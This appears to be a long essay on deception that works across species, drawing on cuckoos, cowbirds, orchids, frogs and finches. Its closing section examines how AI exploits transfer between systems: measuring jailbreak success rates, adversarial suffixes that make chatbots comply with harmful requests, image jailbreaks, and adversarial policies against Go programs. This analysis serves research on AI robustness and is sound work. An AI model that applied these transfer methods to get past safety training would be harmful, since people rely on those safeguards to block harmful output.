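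The common cuckoo's begging call has also worked on the red-winged blackbird of North America, which common cuckoos do not parasitise. The blackbird is a host of the brown-headed cowbird, but in a playback experiment that Tian and colleagues cite, blackbird parents made more feeding trips and brought more food when they heard cuckoo chicks than when they heard cowbird chicks. Familiarity would have favoured the cowbird, so the likelier reason is that a cuckoo chick grows up alone and has to obtain a whole brood's food by itself, whereas a cowbird usually has the host's chicks begging beside it. The cuckoo calls did about as well as the calls of blackbird chicks, and both did better than silence, so the exploit transferred but was not a supernormal stimulus to these parents.

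A begging call can also work poorly on a host that the parasite uses often. Rivers, Blundell and Rothstein (2014), in *Mismatched begging displays between foreign and host offspring reduce brood parasite fitness*, worked on a Kansas prairie where brown-headed cowbirds parasitise more than 70% of the nests of a small songbird, Bell's vireo. They put a single cowbird chick in some vireo nests and a single red-winged blackbird chick in others. The blackbird is closely related to the cowbird but raises its own young, and its chicks begged at least as hard as the cowbird chicks.

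One foreign chick called at least as often as four vireo chicks together, but the vireos brought it significantly less food than they brought to four of their own. In vireo broods, feeding rose with calling, and the rate of calling accounted for 64% of the variation in feeding, compared with 1% for the foreign chicks. The parents were evidently responding to something besides the number of calls. Rivers and colleagues suggest the structure of the calls, the colour of the mouth, or the small area of a single open mouth. The small area would fit the behaviour of reed warblers, which add up mouths as well as calls.

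The cowbirds in vireo nests weighed 19% less than cowbirds in the nests of another host, the dickcissel. That comparison exaggerates the effect of a mismatched call, or at least makes it harder to isolate, because the dickcissel nests also held two host chicks. None of the 13 cowbirds starved, whereas at least two of the blackbirds apparently did. The cowbird's all-purpose begging therefore does work on vireos, though not well.

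### Calls that fit one host

Some parasites adjust their calls to the nest they are in. Tian and colleagues cite Madden and Davies, who found that common cuckoo chicks raised by different hosts develop different calls through experience, and that this brings them more food. The bronze-cuckoo chicks learned to sound like thornbills in a similar way. In *Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races*, Langmore, Maurer and Kilner (2008) found that the chicks' calls first became more varied and that the foster parents' responses then shaped them towards the thornbill's. Chicks would gain little from adjusting their calls if one call worked equally well everywhere.

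However, this tuning is far from universal. Where reed warblers and great reed warblers breed side by side, their own chicks sound quite different, yet cuckoo chicks sound the same in both kinds of nest. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* reports that the calls fledgling cuckoos make between feeds closely match those of their main host, the brown babbler, but fledglings with less common hosts show little or no such match. The calls they make while taking food are much the same whichever species is feeding them. The results hint that one chick can use both a general call and a specialised one, though the samples were small and uneven.

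### The swallows that fed less

Tian and colleagues expected the cuckoo's begging call to work on barn swallows. Cuckoos in their study area in north-eastern China parasitised 62 of 373 Oriental reed warbler nests. An earlier survey found no parasitism in 349 swallow nests, though the team found one case a year from 2021 to 2024 in a nearby village. If cuckoo calls worked on birds in general, the swallows should have fed their chicks more when they heard the calls.

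Over three breeding seasons, the team placed a speaker close to each swallow nest and filmed the parents. Every nest had an hour of silence, and most then had an hour of swallow chick calls and an hour of calls from cuckoo chicks that warblers had raised, in random order. In the last season, the team added the calls of a cuckoo chick that swallows had raised. Both parents made fewer feeding trips when they heard the warbler-reared cuckoos than during silence or swallow calls. The males also made fewer trips when they heard the swallow-reared cuckoo, but the females did not.

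The swallow-reared cuckoo is the weakest part of the experiment. The team found only one such chick and recorded it on a mobile phone when it was about 20 days old. The ten warbler-reared cuckoos were 12 days old. The chick's age, the phone or anything else peculiar to that one chick could explain the difference between the males and the females.

The calls also differed in volume. At the same distance, the swallow calls averaged about 66 decibels, the warbler-reared cuckoos' calls 62 and the swallow-reared cuckoo's 59. Quieter calls might well bring less food, so the comparison between cuckoos and swallows is not quite fair. Volume can't explain why the parents fed less than they did with no calls, but the silent hour always came first, and the parents may have grown tired or wary of the equipment. Both comparisons point the same way despite having different faults, so the fall in feeding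 is probably real.

The reason the call failed is less clear. Recordings of swallow chicks did not reliably increase feeding compared with silence either. Males showed a difference over all three years combined, but not when the team analysed the last season and the earlier two separately, and females showed none. If extra calls from their own species do not make swallows work harder, there was no rule for the cuckoo's call to exploit. Tian and colleagues mention earlier work in which swallows fed needier chicks more, but only up to the limit of what they could catch, so parents already near that limit may have been unable to respond.

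The swallows might also have a defence. Chinese barn swallows attack cuckoos and reject foreign eggs, which suggests that cuckoos parasitised them in the past. So although cuckoos rarely use them as hosts, they are not naive. The experiment shows that the cuckoo's call doesn't work on every species, but we can't tell from it whether swallows resist the call or never followed the rule.

### The cuckoo that sounds like a hawk

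A female common cuckoo lays quickly and in secret, then often gives a loud chuckling call as she leaves. This "kwik-kwik-kwik" call sounds quite like that of a sparrowhawk, which eats small birds. In *Female cuckoo calls misdirect host defences towards the wrong enemy*, York and Davies tested whether the call makes hosts worry about their own safety instead of their eggs.

Researchers played the calls of a female cuckoo, a male cuckoo, a sparrowhawk and a harmless dove at 24 reed warbler nests. The warblers looked around for danger about as often after the female cuckoo's call as after the hawk's. They took no more notice of the male cuckoo's "cuck-oo" than of the dove's call.

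York and Davies then painted one egg brown in each of 72 other nests, set a wooden cuckoo on the nest, and played one of the four calls from a speaker beside it. A day later, the warblers had kept the brown egg in 13 of 17 nests after the female cuckoo's call and 13 of 18 after the hawk's, but in 6 of 17 after the male cuckoo's and 6 of 18 after the dove's. By the third day the overall effect of the calls was less certain, though warblers that had heard the female cuckoo were still more than twice as likely to have kept the egg as those that had heard the male. The calls made no clear difference to how fiercely the warblers mobbed the wooden cuckoo.

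Warblers have good reason to fear female cuckoos, so they might have recognised the call as a cuckoo's. York and Davies therefore played the same four calls to 60 blue tits and great tits at feeders. Sparrowhawks often catch tits, but cuckoos hardly ever use them as hosts. The tits reacted as the warblers did, most likely because the female cuckoo sounded like a hawk. Tits live alongside cuckoos, so they are not strictly naive, but they have had little reason to evolve a response to them. The cuckoo also gains nothing by frightening them. The exploit seems to transfer to tits simply because they share the warblers' fear of hawks.

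Free-range chickens, cinereous tits and magpie-robins have also reacted to the female cuckoo's call, in experiments listed by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) in *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*. *Reactions of wintering passerines to male calls of the European cuckoo* cites a winter test in China on two host species and two potential hosts. All four responded more to the female's call than to the male's, and to a similar extent. The paper's own experiment used the male's call, which doesn't sound like a hawk, and host species reacted much more strongly than non-hosts. We would expect these results if birds must know cuckoos to respond to the male's call, while knowing hawks is enough for the female's.

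Wang and colleagues doubt that the female cuckoo's call works because it resembles a hawk's. They played two-minute recordings to incubating Oriental reed warblers in two parts of China. The cuckoo's call drove birds off 10 of 21 nests in one area and 9 of 23 in the other, while a dove's call drove them off only two nests in each. The sparrowhawk's call worked about as well as the cuckoo's in the first area (9 of 20 nests) but not in the second (4 of 22). They propose that the fast rhythm of the cuckoo's call is alarming in itself, and mention unpublished trials in which a slowed-down version had no effect.

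Their hawk recordings had a slower rhythm than the ones York and Davies used, which may be why some warblers ignored them. That would fit their explanation, but it also means the experiment did not compare the cuckoo's call with the hawk call it most resembles. Either way, many small birds would share the cue. A good test would be to play the call to birds on an island that has never had hawks. If they became alarmed, the rhythm would be the better explanation.

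The female cuckoo's hawk-like call doesn't frighten every species. Marton, Fülöp and colleagues (2021), in *Female common cuckoo calls dampen the mobbing intensity of great reed warbler hosts*, found that great reed warblers attacked a dummy cuckoo less when they heard the call. Wang and colleagues note that an experiment on the yellow-rumped flycatcher, a non-host, gave a contrary result. Sulej, Charalambidou and Golawski (2025), in *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo*, report that the shrikes withstand the call. *Female Cuckoo Calls Are More Effective at Attracting Breeding Male Cuckoos* reports that the female's call attracts hosts, which would be odd if they took the caller for a hawk, unless they were coming to mob it.

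Cuckoos look like hawks as well, with barred chests and yellow eyes. York (2021), in *The Evolution of Predator Resemblance in Avian Brood Parasites*, reviews experiments in which the barring kept tits away and made reed warblers less aggressive. But the warblers still mobbed cuckoos three times as intensely as they mobbed hawks, so they can often tell the two apart. York suggests that the call is harder to recognize as fake because it is brief and females seldom give it, so hosts have few chances to learn. A warbler that ignores a real hawk may also be killed before it can learn from the mistake.

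### Broad and narrow deceivers

The common cuckoo's eggs fool far fewer species than its hawk-like chuckle does. The cuckoo uses many hosts, but each female belongs to a race that specialises in one of them and usually lays eggs resembling that host's. One host may therefore accept an egg that another would reject. Reed warblers accepted nearly all well-matched model eggs but often threw out badly matched ones. The difference between the egg and the chuckle cannot be due to the deceiver's ancestry or way of life, because the same bird uses both tricks. A warbler's eggs have a look particular to warblers, and often to one female, whereas a great many small birds have reason to flee from a hawk.

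Cowbirds show a similar contrast between species. Brown-headed and shiny cowbirds have each laid in the nests of more than 200 species, and their chicks show little mimicry of any of them. The screaming cowbird relies mainly on one host, the baywing. *Begging Behaviour and Host Exploitation in Parasitic Cowbirds* (Dearborn and Lichtenstein, 2002) describes its young as almost identical to the host's in appearance and voice until they can feed themselves, even though the adults of the two species look and sound very different. The generalists can use many hosts, but they get poor care from hosts such as the vireo. Screaming cowbirds probably get better care from baywings, though much of their disguise would be useless in another species' nest.

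Many orchids deceive insects, and the number of species they attract depends on the trick. Food-deceptive orchids offer no nectar but have bright flowers like those of plants that do. They attract various bees, especially inexperienced ones, because "colourful flowers contain food" is a useful rule for any bee. After visiting a few empty flowers, the bees tend to go elsewhere. Sexually deceptive orchids imitate female insects. The early spider orchid of Europe, for example, gives off a blend of waxy compounds very similar to the one on the body of a female mining bee, and males of that species pick up pollen while trying to mate with the flower. Most sexually deceptive orchids attract only one or a few species, because males of other species seek a different scent.

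Fooling only a few species can also benefit the deceiver. An orchid's pollen is wasted if the insect takes it to another kind of flower, so an orchid may do better with one faithful pollinator than with ten that also visit other flowers. A katydid has less reason to be selective, because it can eat any cicada it lures. Sexually deceptive orchids may therefore fool few species partly because selection has favoured it, as well as because few species respond to their scent.

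One trick can work on many species even when it imitates a sexual signal, if the receiver relies on something simple. Marshall and Hill mention a predatory firefly, *Photuris versicolor*, that answers the flashes of males from up to eleven other species, and the bolas spider, which lures males of at least two moth species with imitation scent. The firefly, like the katydid, has to time its reply correctly, and other researchers have traced its range of prey to a single mechanism that works for many kinds. A moth's scent is a particular mixture of chemicals, so the spider has to produce a close match.

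Tricks that use a widely shared cue tend to work on new species, while tricks that copy one receiver's private signal mostly do not. This explanation can become circular, since it is easy to call a cue "shared" after a trick has worked on a new species and "private" after it has failed. Gloag and Kacelnik came closest to avoiding this, because they worked out the wrens' rule before trying the same calls on great tits. The same could be done for barn swallows by playing their own chicks' calls at several rates. If feeding rose with the rate and the cuckoo's call still failed, the swallows would have a rule that the cuckoo can't trigger. If feeding didn't change, they would not be using that cue.

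## Do related species share a weakness by descent or because they rely on the same cues?

The small birds that fear the female cuckoo's hawk-like chuckle may have inherited that fear from a common ancestor, or each species may have acquired it separately because hawks hunt them all. It is hard to tell which, because related species tend to live in similar ways. The answer affects how to predict whether a trick will work on a new species. The responses of the species' relatives are the best guide if descent is the main reason, while its diet and predators are more useful if the pattern comes mainly from reliance on the same cue.

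Biologists have argued about this mainly in connection with courtship. *Star finches Neochmia ruficauda have a visual preference for white dot patterns* (Mizuno and Soma, 2022) gives the example of a water mite whose males make vibrations like those of its prey. The female responds as if hunting, which helps the male pass her his sperm. This is *sensory exploitation*, in which a signal evolves to fit a bias that receivers already had. Michael Ryan introduced the term in 1990. In an interview with Sridhar for *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990* (2017), he described the idea as closely related to Tinbergen's supernormal stimulus. Despite the name, the signal need not be an exploit, because the female may lose nothing by responding.

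The usual test is to look at relatives that lack the signal. If the bias came first, they should respond to the signal too, even though their own males never produce it. Sometimes no living species produces it. Welsh and colleagues (2025) mention two cricket species that prefer long trills, which no cricket has yet evolved. However, the test alone can't show that relatives inherited the bias from one ancestor, because they might have acquired it separately, for example by hunting the same prey.

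### The túngara frog's chuck

The best-known case is the túngara frog of Central America and northern South America. The male's call always contains a whine, which drops from about 700 to 400 hertz in a third of a second. The whine alone is enough to attract a female, but he can add up to seven "chucks", bursts of sound lasting about 40 milliseconds each. According to Wilhite and Ryan (2024), adding a chuck makes a male five times as attractive. It also makes the call more attractive to frog-eating bats and blood-sucking midges.

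Ryan and Stanley Rand wanted to know whether the female preference for chucks evolved before males made them. They tested *Engystomops coloradorum*, a related frog from Ecuador whose males do not chuck. Ryan told Sridhar that he avoided the túngara frog's closest relative because some of its populations reportedly made complex calls. The *E. coloradorum* females preferred their own males' call when the researchers added three túngara chucks to it. In 1993, Ryan and Rand concluded that both species had inherited the preference from an ancestor that lived before the chuck evolved.

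Tárano and Ryan then looked for the preference in a more distant relative from Venezuela, in *No pre-existing biases for heterospecific call traits in the frog Physalaemus enesefae* (2002). They gave at least 20 females a choice between their own species' call and the same call with a chuck added, and repeated the test with three other features of related frogs' calls. The females did not prefer any of the altered calls. Tárano and Ryan suggested that the preference arose after this species' lineage split from the túngara group. That is compatible with the earlier result, but it means the evidence for an inherited bias came from very few species.

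### One chuck or three

Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, tested *E. coloradorum* again, along with two other relatives whose males do not chuck. Each female sat in the middle of a dark chamber between two speakers. One played a male of her own species and the other played the same male with a single túngara chuck added. Ron combined the results with earlier one-chuck experiments on other frogs:

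| Frog | Do males chuck? | Females choosing the chuck |
|---|---|---|
| Túngara frog | Yes | 3,135 of 3,662 (86%) |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| *E. coloradorum* | No | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| *P. enesefae* | No | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| *E.* "species D" | No | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| *E. randi* | No | 5 of 19 (26%) |

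Only the two groups whose males produce chucks had a statistically significant preference for them. We would expect this if the signal and the preference evolved together, each favouring the other, rather than the preference coming first.

Ron placed these results on a family tree built from DNA to estimate what the frogs' ancestors preferred. The method calculates which ancestral states would make the present pattern most likely, given assumed rates at which species gain and lose a preference. One old origin is the simplest explanation if every branch has the preference, while several recent origins are more likely if only scattered branches have it. Ron found that the group's common ancestor probably lacked the preference, which later arose at least twice.

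Ron also suspected that the females in the original experiment were responding to the extra energy of the three chucks and not to the chucks themselves. One chuck adds 7% to the energy of a túngara frog's call and 29% to that of an *E. coloradorum* call, but three chucks almost double the energy of the *E. coloradorum* call, and frogs often prefer more energetic calls. If he was right, the females still had a bias that males could exploit, but it was much broader than a preference for chucks.

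The two experiments therefore do not contradict each other directly. A female might ignore one chuck and respond to three, either because three carry more energy or because the bias is weak and needs a stronger stimulus. Researchers could test this by giving *E. coloradorum* females a choice between the three-chuck call and a plain call with the same total energy. If the females still chose the chucks, energy alone would not explain the original result.

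Ron's samples were also small. With 20 females, at least 15 must choose the same call for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If 70% of *E. coloradorum* females really preferred the chuck, an experiment this size would miss it more than half the time. It would detect a preference as strong as the túngara frog's about 95% of the time, so a strong preference is unlikely but a weak one is quite possible. Ron also reports that *E. randi* significantly preferred the plain call (P = 0.041), but the standard exact test gives P = 0.064.

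Inferences from the family tree are also sensitive to missing species. Ron had preference data for only about half the species in the group. When he gave each untested species or population an even chance of having the preference, the average probability that the common ancestor had it was 0.485 over 20 runs, which is too close to even to settle the question. Ron describes the old account as unequivocally lacking support, but this lack of support isn't strong evidence against an ancestral preference.

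Sensory exploitation may still hold in a more limited form. The túngara frog and *E. petersi* belong to the same branch of the group. In the two *E. petersi* populations whose males do not chuck, 26 of 40 females chose the chuck. This could be chance, or a mild preference that came before the chuck on that branch. Ron accepts that the preference may have come first, at least for the túngara frog.

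His measurements also suggest that the ear alone doesn't explain the preference. Researchers had proposed that a whine stimulates a frog's inner-ear organ for low sounds and that a chuck also stimulates its organ for higher sounds. But 38% of the energy in *E. coloradorum*'s plain call is in the higher organ's range, compared with 13% in the Yasuní frogs' call with a chuck. The higher organ is most sensitive at 2.13 kilohertz in the túngara frog, 2.23 in *E. coloradorum* and 2.16 in *P. enesefae*. These frogs have inherited much the same ear but don't all share the preference, so the difference probably lies in how their brains process the sound.

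Later papers have not resolved the dispute. *Development of Communication Behaviour*, a review of how túngara frogs develop their responses to calls, repeats Ryan and Rand's result. Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, call the frogs a notable example of a bias that came before the signal, although they had also referred readers to Ron in their 2022 paper. Ryan told Sridhar in 2016 that the main findings of his 1990 paper still held, and mentioned a review of a couple of hundred studies that he saw as supporting sensory exploitation and similar ideas. Those studies may well support the general idea, but they can't show what *E. coloradorum* females prefer.

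### Networks with a frog's past

Researchers can give artificial neural networks different evolutionary histories, which they cannot do with frogs. In *History influences signal recognition*, Phelps and Ryan (2000) did this by selecting networks to recognise different series of calls before they had to recognise the túngara frog's. One series followed the calls that the frog's ancestors probably made.

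All the networks became equally good at recognising the túngara call, but their responses to unfamiliar calls differed. Phelps and Ryan compared these responses with the choices of real females. The more closely a network's history resembled the frog's, the better its responses predicted the females' choices.

This is the most direct evidence that history helps determine which new stimuli will work. Earlier calls had influenced which of several possible rules each network learned. As with the stars-and-moons classifier, testing only on familiar examples would not have revealed the difference.

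Phelps, Ryan and Rand extended this work in *Vestigial preference functions in neural networks and túngara frogs* (2001). Their networks developed a bias towards calls resembling those of their ancestors, which helped predict a response in real frogs that no one had yet tested for. When the researchers tested live túngara females, they found a strong attraction to sounds resembling the probable call of a recent ancestor.

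The experiments have two limitations. Researchers estimate the ancestral calls from the calls of living species, so a mistake in the family tree could produce a mistaken history. The result also shows that the past matters without separating inheritance from the surroundings in which earlier generations lived, because each generation of networks inherited connections that had adapted to a particular series of calls.

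A bias that networks learn in one task doesn't always spread to another, and when it does, the two can still separate later. In *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, Fuller (2009) used networks to test whether a taste for food of a certain colour produces a taste for mates of that colour. When she selected networks for both preferences at once, the two evolved independently. When she selected only for the food preference, the mating preference shifted in the same direction, but the effect was small and inconsistent.

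### White dots and hungry finches

About a quarter of the 134 species of estrildid finches, a family of small seed-eating birds, have white dots in their plumage. The family's common ancestor probably had none. Mizuno and Soma wondered whether the dots exploit an older interest in small, pale food such as seeds and termites. They had already found that star finches, which have conspicuous dots, looked at printed white dots more often than at stripes. In 2023 they reported on 95 birds from 12 species, some dotted and some not.

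Each bird spent an hour in a cage with white dots printed on paper in one cup and white stripes in another. The researchers tested each bird first when it was hungry and again the next day when it had food, and counted how often it looked at each pattern. Hungry birds directed an estimated 61.5% of their looks at the dots (95% interval 50.7% to 70.3%). With food available, the estimate fell to 56.1%, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. Neither species with dotted plumage nor species that eat termites showed a clearly stronger preference for dots than other species.

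Species without the signal seem to share the preference, a pattern that was missing in the frogs. Mizuno and Soma take this as evidence that the birds' common ancestor had the preference, but their analysis gives only a 62.2% probability that it did when hungry, and 52%, barely above even, when it had food. The sample was uneven, with 26 star finches but only one painted firetail. The tests also ran in a fixed order, so a bird might have looked less on the second day because it had learned that the paper held no food.

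The finches share a diet as well as an ancestor. All the species eat seeds, and the birds in the experiment came from breeders or laboratories that fed them seeds, so each bird could have learned for itself that small pale dots are worth looking at. Mizuno and Soma acknowledge that they could not control for what the birds had seen before, including round seeds and the bars of their cages. The preference may be inherited, but a shared diet would explain the results about as well. The experiment also measured looking rather than mate choice, so it can't show whether the preference led to the evolution of dotted feathers.

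### Roads that resemble water

The case for shared cues is stronger when distantly related animals make the same mistake. Light reflected from still water tends to be horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Many flying insects that breed in water use this light to find it. Dry asphalt, dark glass and shiny black plastic can polarise light in the same way, sometimes more strongly than water does.

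In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) describe mayflies near a stream swarming, mating and laying eggs on a road, where the eggs could not survive. Shininess alone did not attract them, because they gathered over test surfaces of shiny black plastic but ignored shiny white plastic and aluminium, which do not reflect light with strong horizontal polarisation. Horváth and other colleagues later found caddisflies swarming at glass buildings beside the Danube in Budapest. Dragonflies, water beetles and water bugs also respond to polarised reflections.

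These insects belong to groups that separated hundreds of millions of years ago. Water beetles and water bugs descend from land insects, so they must have evolved the habit of seeking water to live in separately from mayflies. They did not have to evolve every part of it separately, because insect eyes are well suited to detecting polarised light. The groups may have inherited this ability from a distant ancestor, and living in water gave each of them a reason to use it in the same way. Asphalt was not designed to deceive insects, but it fools them because it polarises reflected light as water does.

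Plastic in the sea may be a similar trap for seabirds. Albatrosses, petrels and shearwaters belong to one order of birds, and some of them find food by the smell of dimethyl sulfide, a gas released when small animals graze on algae. In *Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds* (2016), Savoca and colleagues left plastic beads in the ocean off California for about three weeks and found that the beads then gave off the gas. They also compared records of what seabirds had swallowed and found that species that respond to the gas ate plastic nearly six times as often as species that do not.

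Dell'Ariccia and colleagues objected in 2017 that Savoca's team had misclassified some species and chosen unsuitable variables for the comparison. They also doubted that nesting habits, which the analysis included, had much to do with eating plastic. Savoca and colleagues defended their conclusions. The beads show that floating plastic can acquire the smell, but not that birds swallow it for that reason. Since the birds are fairly closely related, the comparison would also need to rule out other inherited habits, such as feeding at the surface, as explanations. The comparison is much weaker evidence for a shared cue than the experiments with insects on asphalt, in which researchers changed the surface and watched the response.

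Responses to sound are another case, though this one involves no deception. Sandoval and Wilson (2022) played the "chick-a-dee" calls of North American chickadees to resident birds in the American tropics. Across 138 trials, birds of 38 species from 14 families came within five metres of the speaker. Species whose own calls resembled the recording were no more likely to approach than others. Sandoval and Wilson conclude that the response is innate, because it did not depend on whether migrants that might know the call were nearby. But the residents could have learned to approach similar alarm calls from their neighbours. Even if the response is innate, it could come from a very old ancestor or from something useful about that kind of sound.

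The same question applies to the túngara frog's chuck. Bats and midges prefer calls with chucks, while several of the frog's close relatives showed no clear preference. People seem to share the bats' preference. *UT Austin's Which Mating Call to Choose?* describes an online game, led by Logan James, in which more than 4,000 people chose between pairs of calls from 16 species. Players tended to prefer the same call as the females of the species, especially when that call was lower in pitch or had additions such as trills, clicks and chucks.

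Ryan, who took part in the study, attributes the agreement to basic features of the nervous system that animals inherited from distant ancestors. That would be descent, but from ancestors too distant to explain why *E. coloradorum* lacks a clear preference for a single chuck. Bats might have their own reason to prefer calls with chucks if these are easier to locate. The experiments also differed, because bats and people heard complete túngara calls, while the related frogs heard a chuck added to their own species' call. Even so, how closely species were related was a poor predictor of which ones would respond.

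### Separating descent from surroundings

Counting species can make the evidence for a shared cue look stronger than it is. Suppose five species all respond to a trick. If each independently had a one-half chance of acquiring the response, the chance that all five would have it is 1 in 32. But if they inherited the response unchanged from one ancestor, which had a one-half chance of having it, the chance is one half, however many descendants there are. Twelve finch species may therefore provide little more evidence than one, and twelve chatbots built on the same base model may not be independent systems either.

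A better comparison would include close relatives with different ways of life and distantly related species with similar ones. For the insects, researchers would place the same polarising surfaces near water beetles, land beetles and mayflies. If both kinds of beetle landed on them, an inherited response would be more likely. If water beetles and mayflies landed but land beetles did not, searching for water would be the better explanation for the mistake. Researchers would need to test several groups like this, since one pair of relatives could differ for many other reasons.

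Researchers could test whether a response is learned by changing the animals' experience. For example, they could hatch finches from several species, feed half of each species round pale seeds and the other half food of a different shape and colour, then show them all the printed dots. They would also have to keep the young birds from seeing dotted feathers. If diet made no difference, the preference would probably be inherited, but that wouldn't show whether the species got it from a common ancestor or evolved it separately because their ancestors all ate seeds.

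Networks would allow a cleaner experiment than frogs, because researchers can change what a frog hears but not what its ancestors heard. Researchers could take networks evolved on different ancestral calls and train copies of each network in the same several ways. If networks with the same ancestors still responded alike to unfamiliar calls after different training, the inherited connections would matter most. If unrelated networks came to respond alike after the same training, their recent training calls would matter more.

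## How often do exploits carry over from one AI system to another?

Transfer is easier to test in AI systems than in frogs or finches, because researchers can run the same input on dozens of models. Published transfer rates range from zero to more than 80%. This spread partly reflects real differences between exploits and models, and partly differences in how researchers count transfers.

### Measuring transfer

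A *transfer rate* is the share of exploits developed on the source system that also work, unchanged, on the target system. It needs a baseline, which is how often the target fails without the exploit. If a chatbot already complies with 8% of harmful requests when someone asks plainly, an exploit that raises this to 10% has little effect.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so two experiments on the same model could report 1% and 63% depending on how many attempts they allow. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so an exploit may fail when researchers repeat it on the model it was developed on. If it works only half the time on that model, a 40% transfer rate to another model is close to the most anyone could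 expect.

Measuring transfer also requires deciding what counts as success. The rules of Go determine who won a game, and an image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a chatbot's reply is harder to judge. Researchers often use another language model to judge replies, and it may count one as a success because it sounds cooperative, even if it contains nothing harmful.

Transfer from model A to model B can differ from transfer in the other direction. Suppose researchers try the same 1,000 exploits on both models, and 100 work on A, 500 on B and 50 on both. Half of A's exploits transfer to B, but only a tenth of B's transfer to A. This looks like a finding about the exploits, yet the two models are failing independently, since half of all the exploits work on B whether or not they work on A. In general,

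P(B | A) / P(A | B) = P(B) / P(A)

Suppose 1,000 exploits are tested on two models, and 100 work on model A, 500 work on model B, and 90 work on both. Then 90% of the exploits that work on A also work on B, but only 18% of those that work on B also work on A. This imbalance shows only that B is easier to fool. If the models failed independently, the two rates would be 50% and 10%, so each is 1.8 times what independence predicts. That excess is evidence that the models fail together, though it could still arise because some exploits are stronger than others.

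The formula assumes that researchers try every exploit on both models. In practice, attackers usually develop exploits for each model separately. They may have to work harder on a resistant model and end up with better exploits, which would be a second reason for the imbalance.

### Early results on images and text

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2014) altered pictures of handwritten digits so slightly that people could still read them. The alterations reduced a network's accuracy to zero, whereas with random noise about 16 times as strong, the network still classified roughly half the pictures correctly. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with different architectures or starting weights, and even networks trained on a separate half of the data.

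Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that exploits carried over between quite different kinds of learner, such as neural networks and decision trees. They also attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without seeing how the classifiers worked. They used 800 queries to each classifier to build a stand-in model, and pictures altered to fool the stand-ins also fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%.

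Both results are old and concern small images of digits. Liu and colleagues (2017) found that photographs altered to fool one network often fooled a second, but seldom made it give the specific wrong answer the attacker had chosen. Studies that count any error will therefore report much more transfer than those that require a specific one.

The best-known early result on text comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Zou and colleagues used small open models to find strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the model comply, then tried the strings on commercial chatbots. Plain requests succeeded about 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 8% on GPT-4. The rates rose to about 87% and 47% when a request counted as successful if any of several strings worked. Strings from a single search reached only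 about 35% on GPT-4, so part of the 47% came from having several tries. Claude 2 complied with only about 2% of the requests.

Those chatbots are long out of date, and later work has narrowed the claim. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested such strings on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. The type of safety training made a large difference. Models trained to imitate example conversations were easy to fool even when they refused plain requests, while models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers mostly resisted even strings developed directly on them. Vicuna, one of the open models Zou and colleagues used to develop their strings, belongs to the first group, so their choice of models may partly explain why the strings transferred well.

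Many language models now accept pictures, so images can also carry jailbreaks. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models of this kind in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Their altered images reliably worked on the model or group of models used to develop them, but hardly ever on another, whether or not the models shared the same underlying language model or image-processing component.

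They found partial transfer only between training stages of one model and between models with identical starting points and slightly different training data. They could improve transfer to a chosen target by developing the image on many models very similar to it. They tested one general method, so another might do better. But the earlier finding that altered digits easily fooled unrelated classifiers did not reliably predict what would happen with these models.

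### A losing strategy that beats Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins. Since the late 2010s, the best programs have been far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time.

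Wang and colleagues trained a second program by having it play KataGo repeatedly, learning only from its own side of the games. The program first found a way to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing in such positions, and the exploit never worked again.

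When they repeated the training against this version, the attacking program found a more serious exploit. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until just before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting well above human strength, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The attacker still loses to human amateurs.

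Wang and colleagues then ran the same attacker, without retraining, against two other programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The attacker was at a disadvantage because it plans ahead by simulating KataGo's replies, and its new opponents did not play KataGo's moves.

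People can use the exploit too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, and he beat Leela Zero. Other players have since used rings to beat several more programs. These wins are good evidence that the programs share the weakness, and they suggest that it is more widespread than the attacker's low scores indicate. They are not transfer in the strict sense, because a person adjusts to each opponent during the game.

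Exploits transferred unevenly even between versions of KataGo. One attacker was trained on the newest version and another on an older, weaker one, and each did better against the version it was trained on. Programs therefore can't simply be ranked by how easy they are to fool.

### Defending the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings of stones as the starting point for a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

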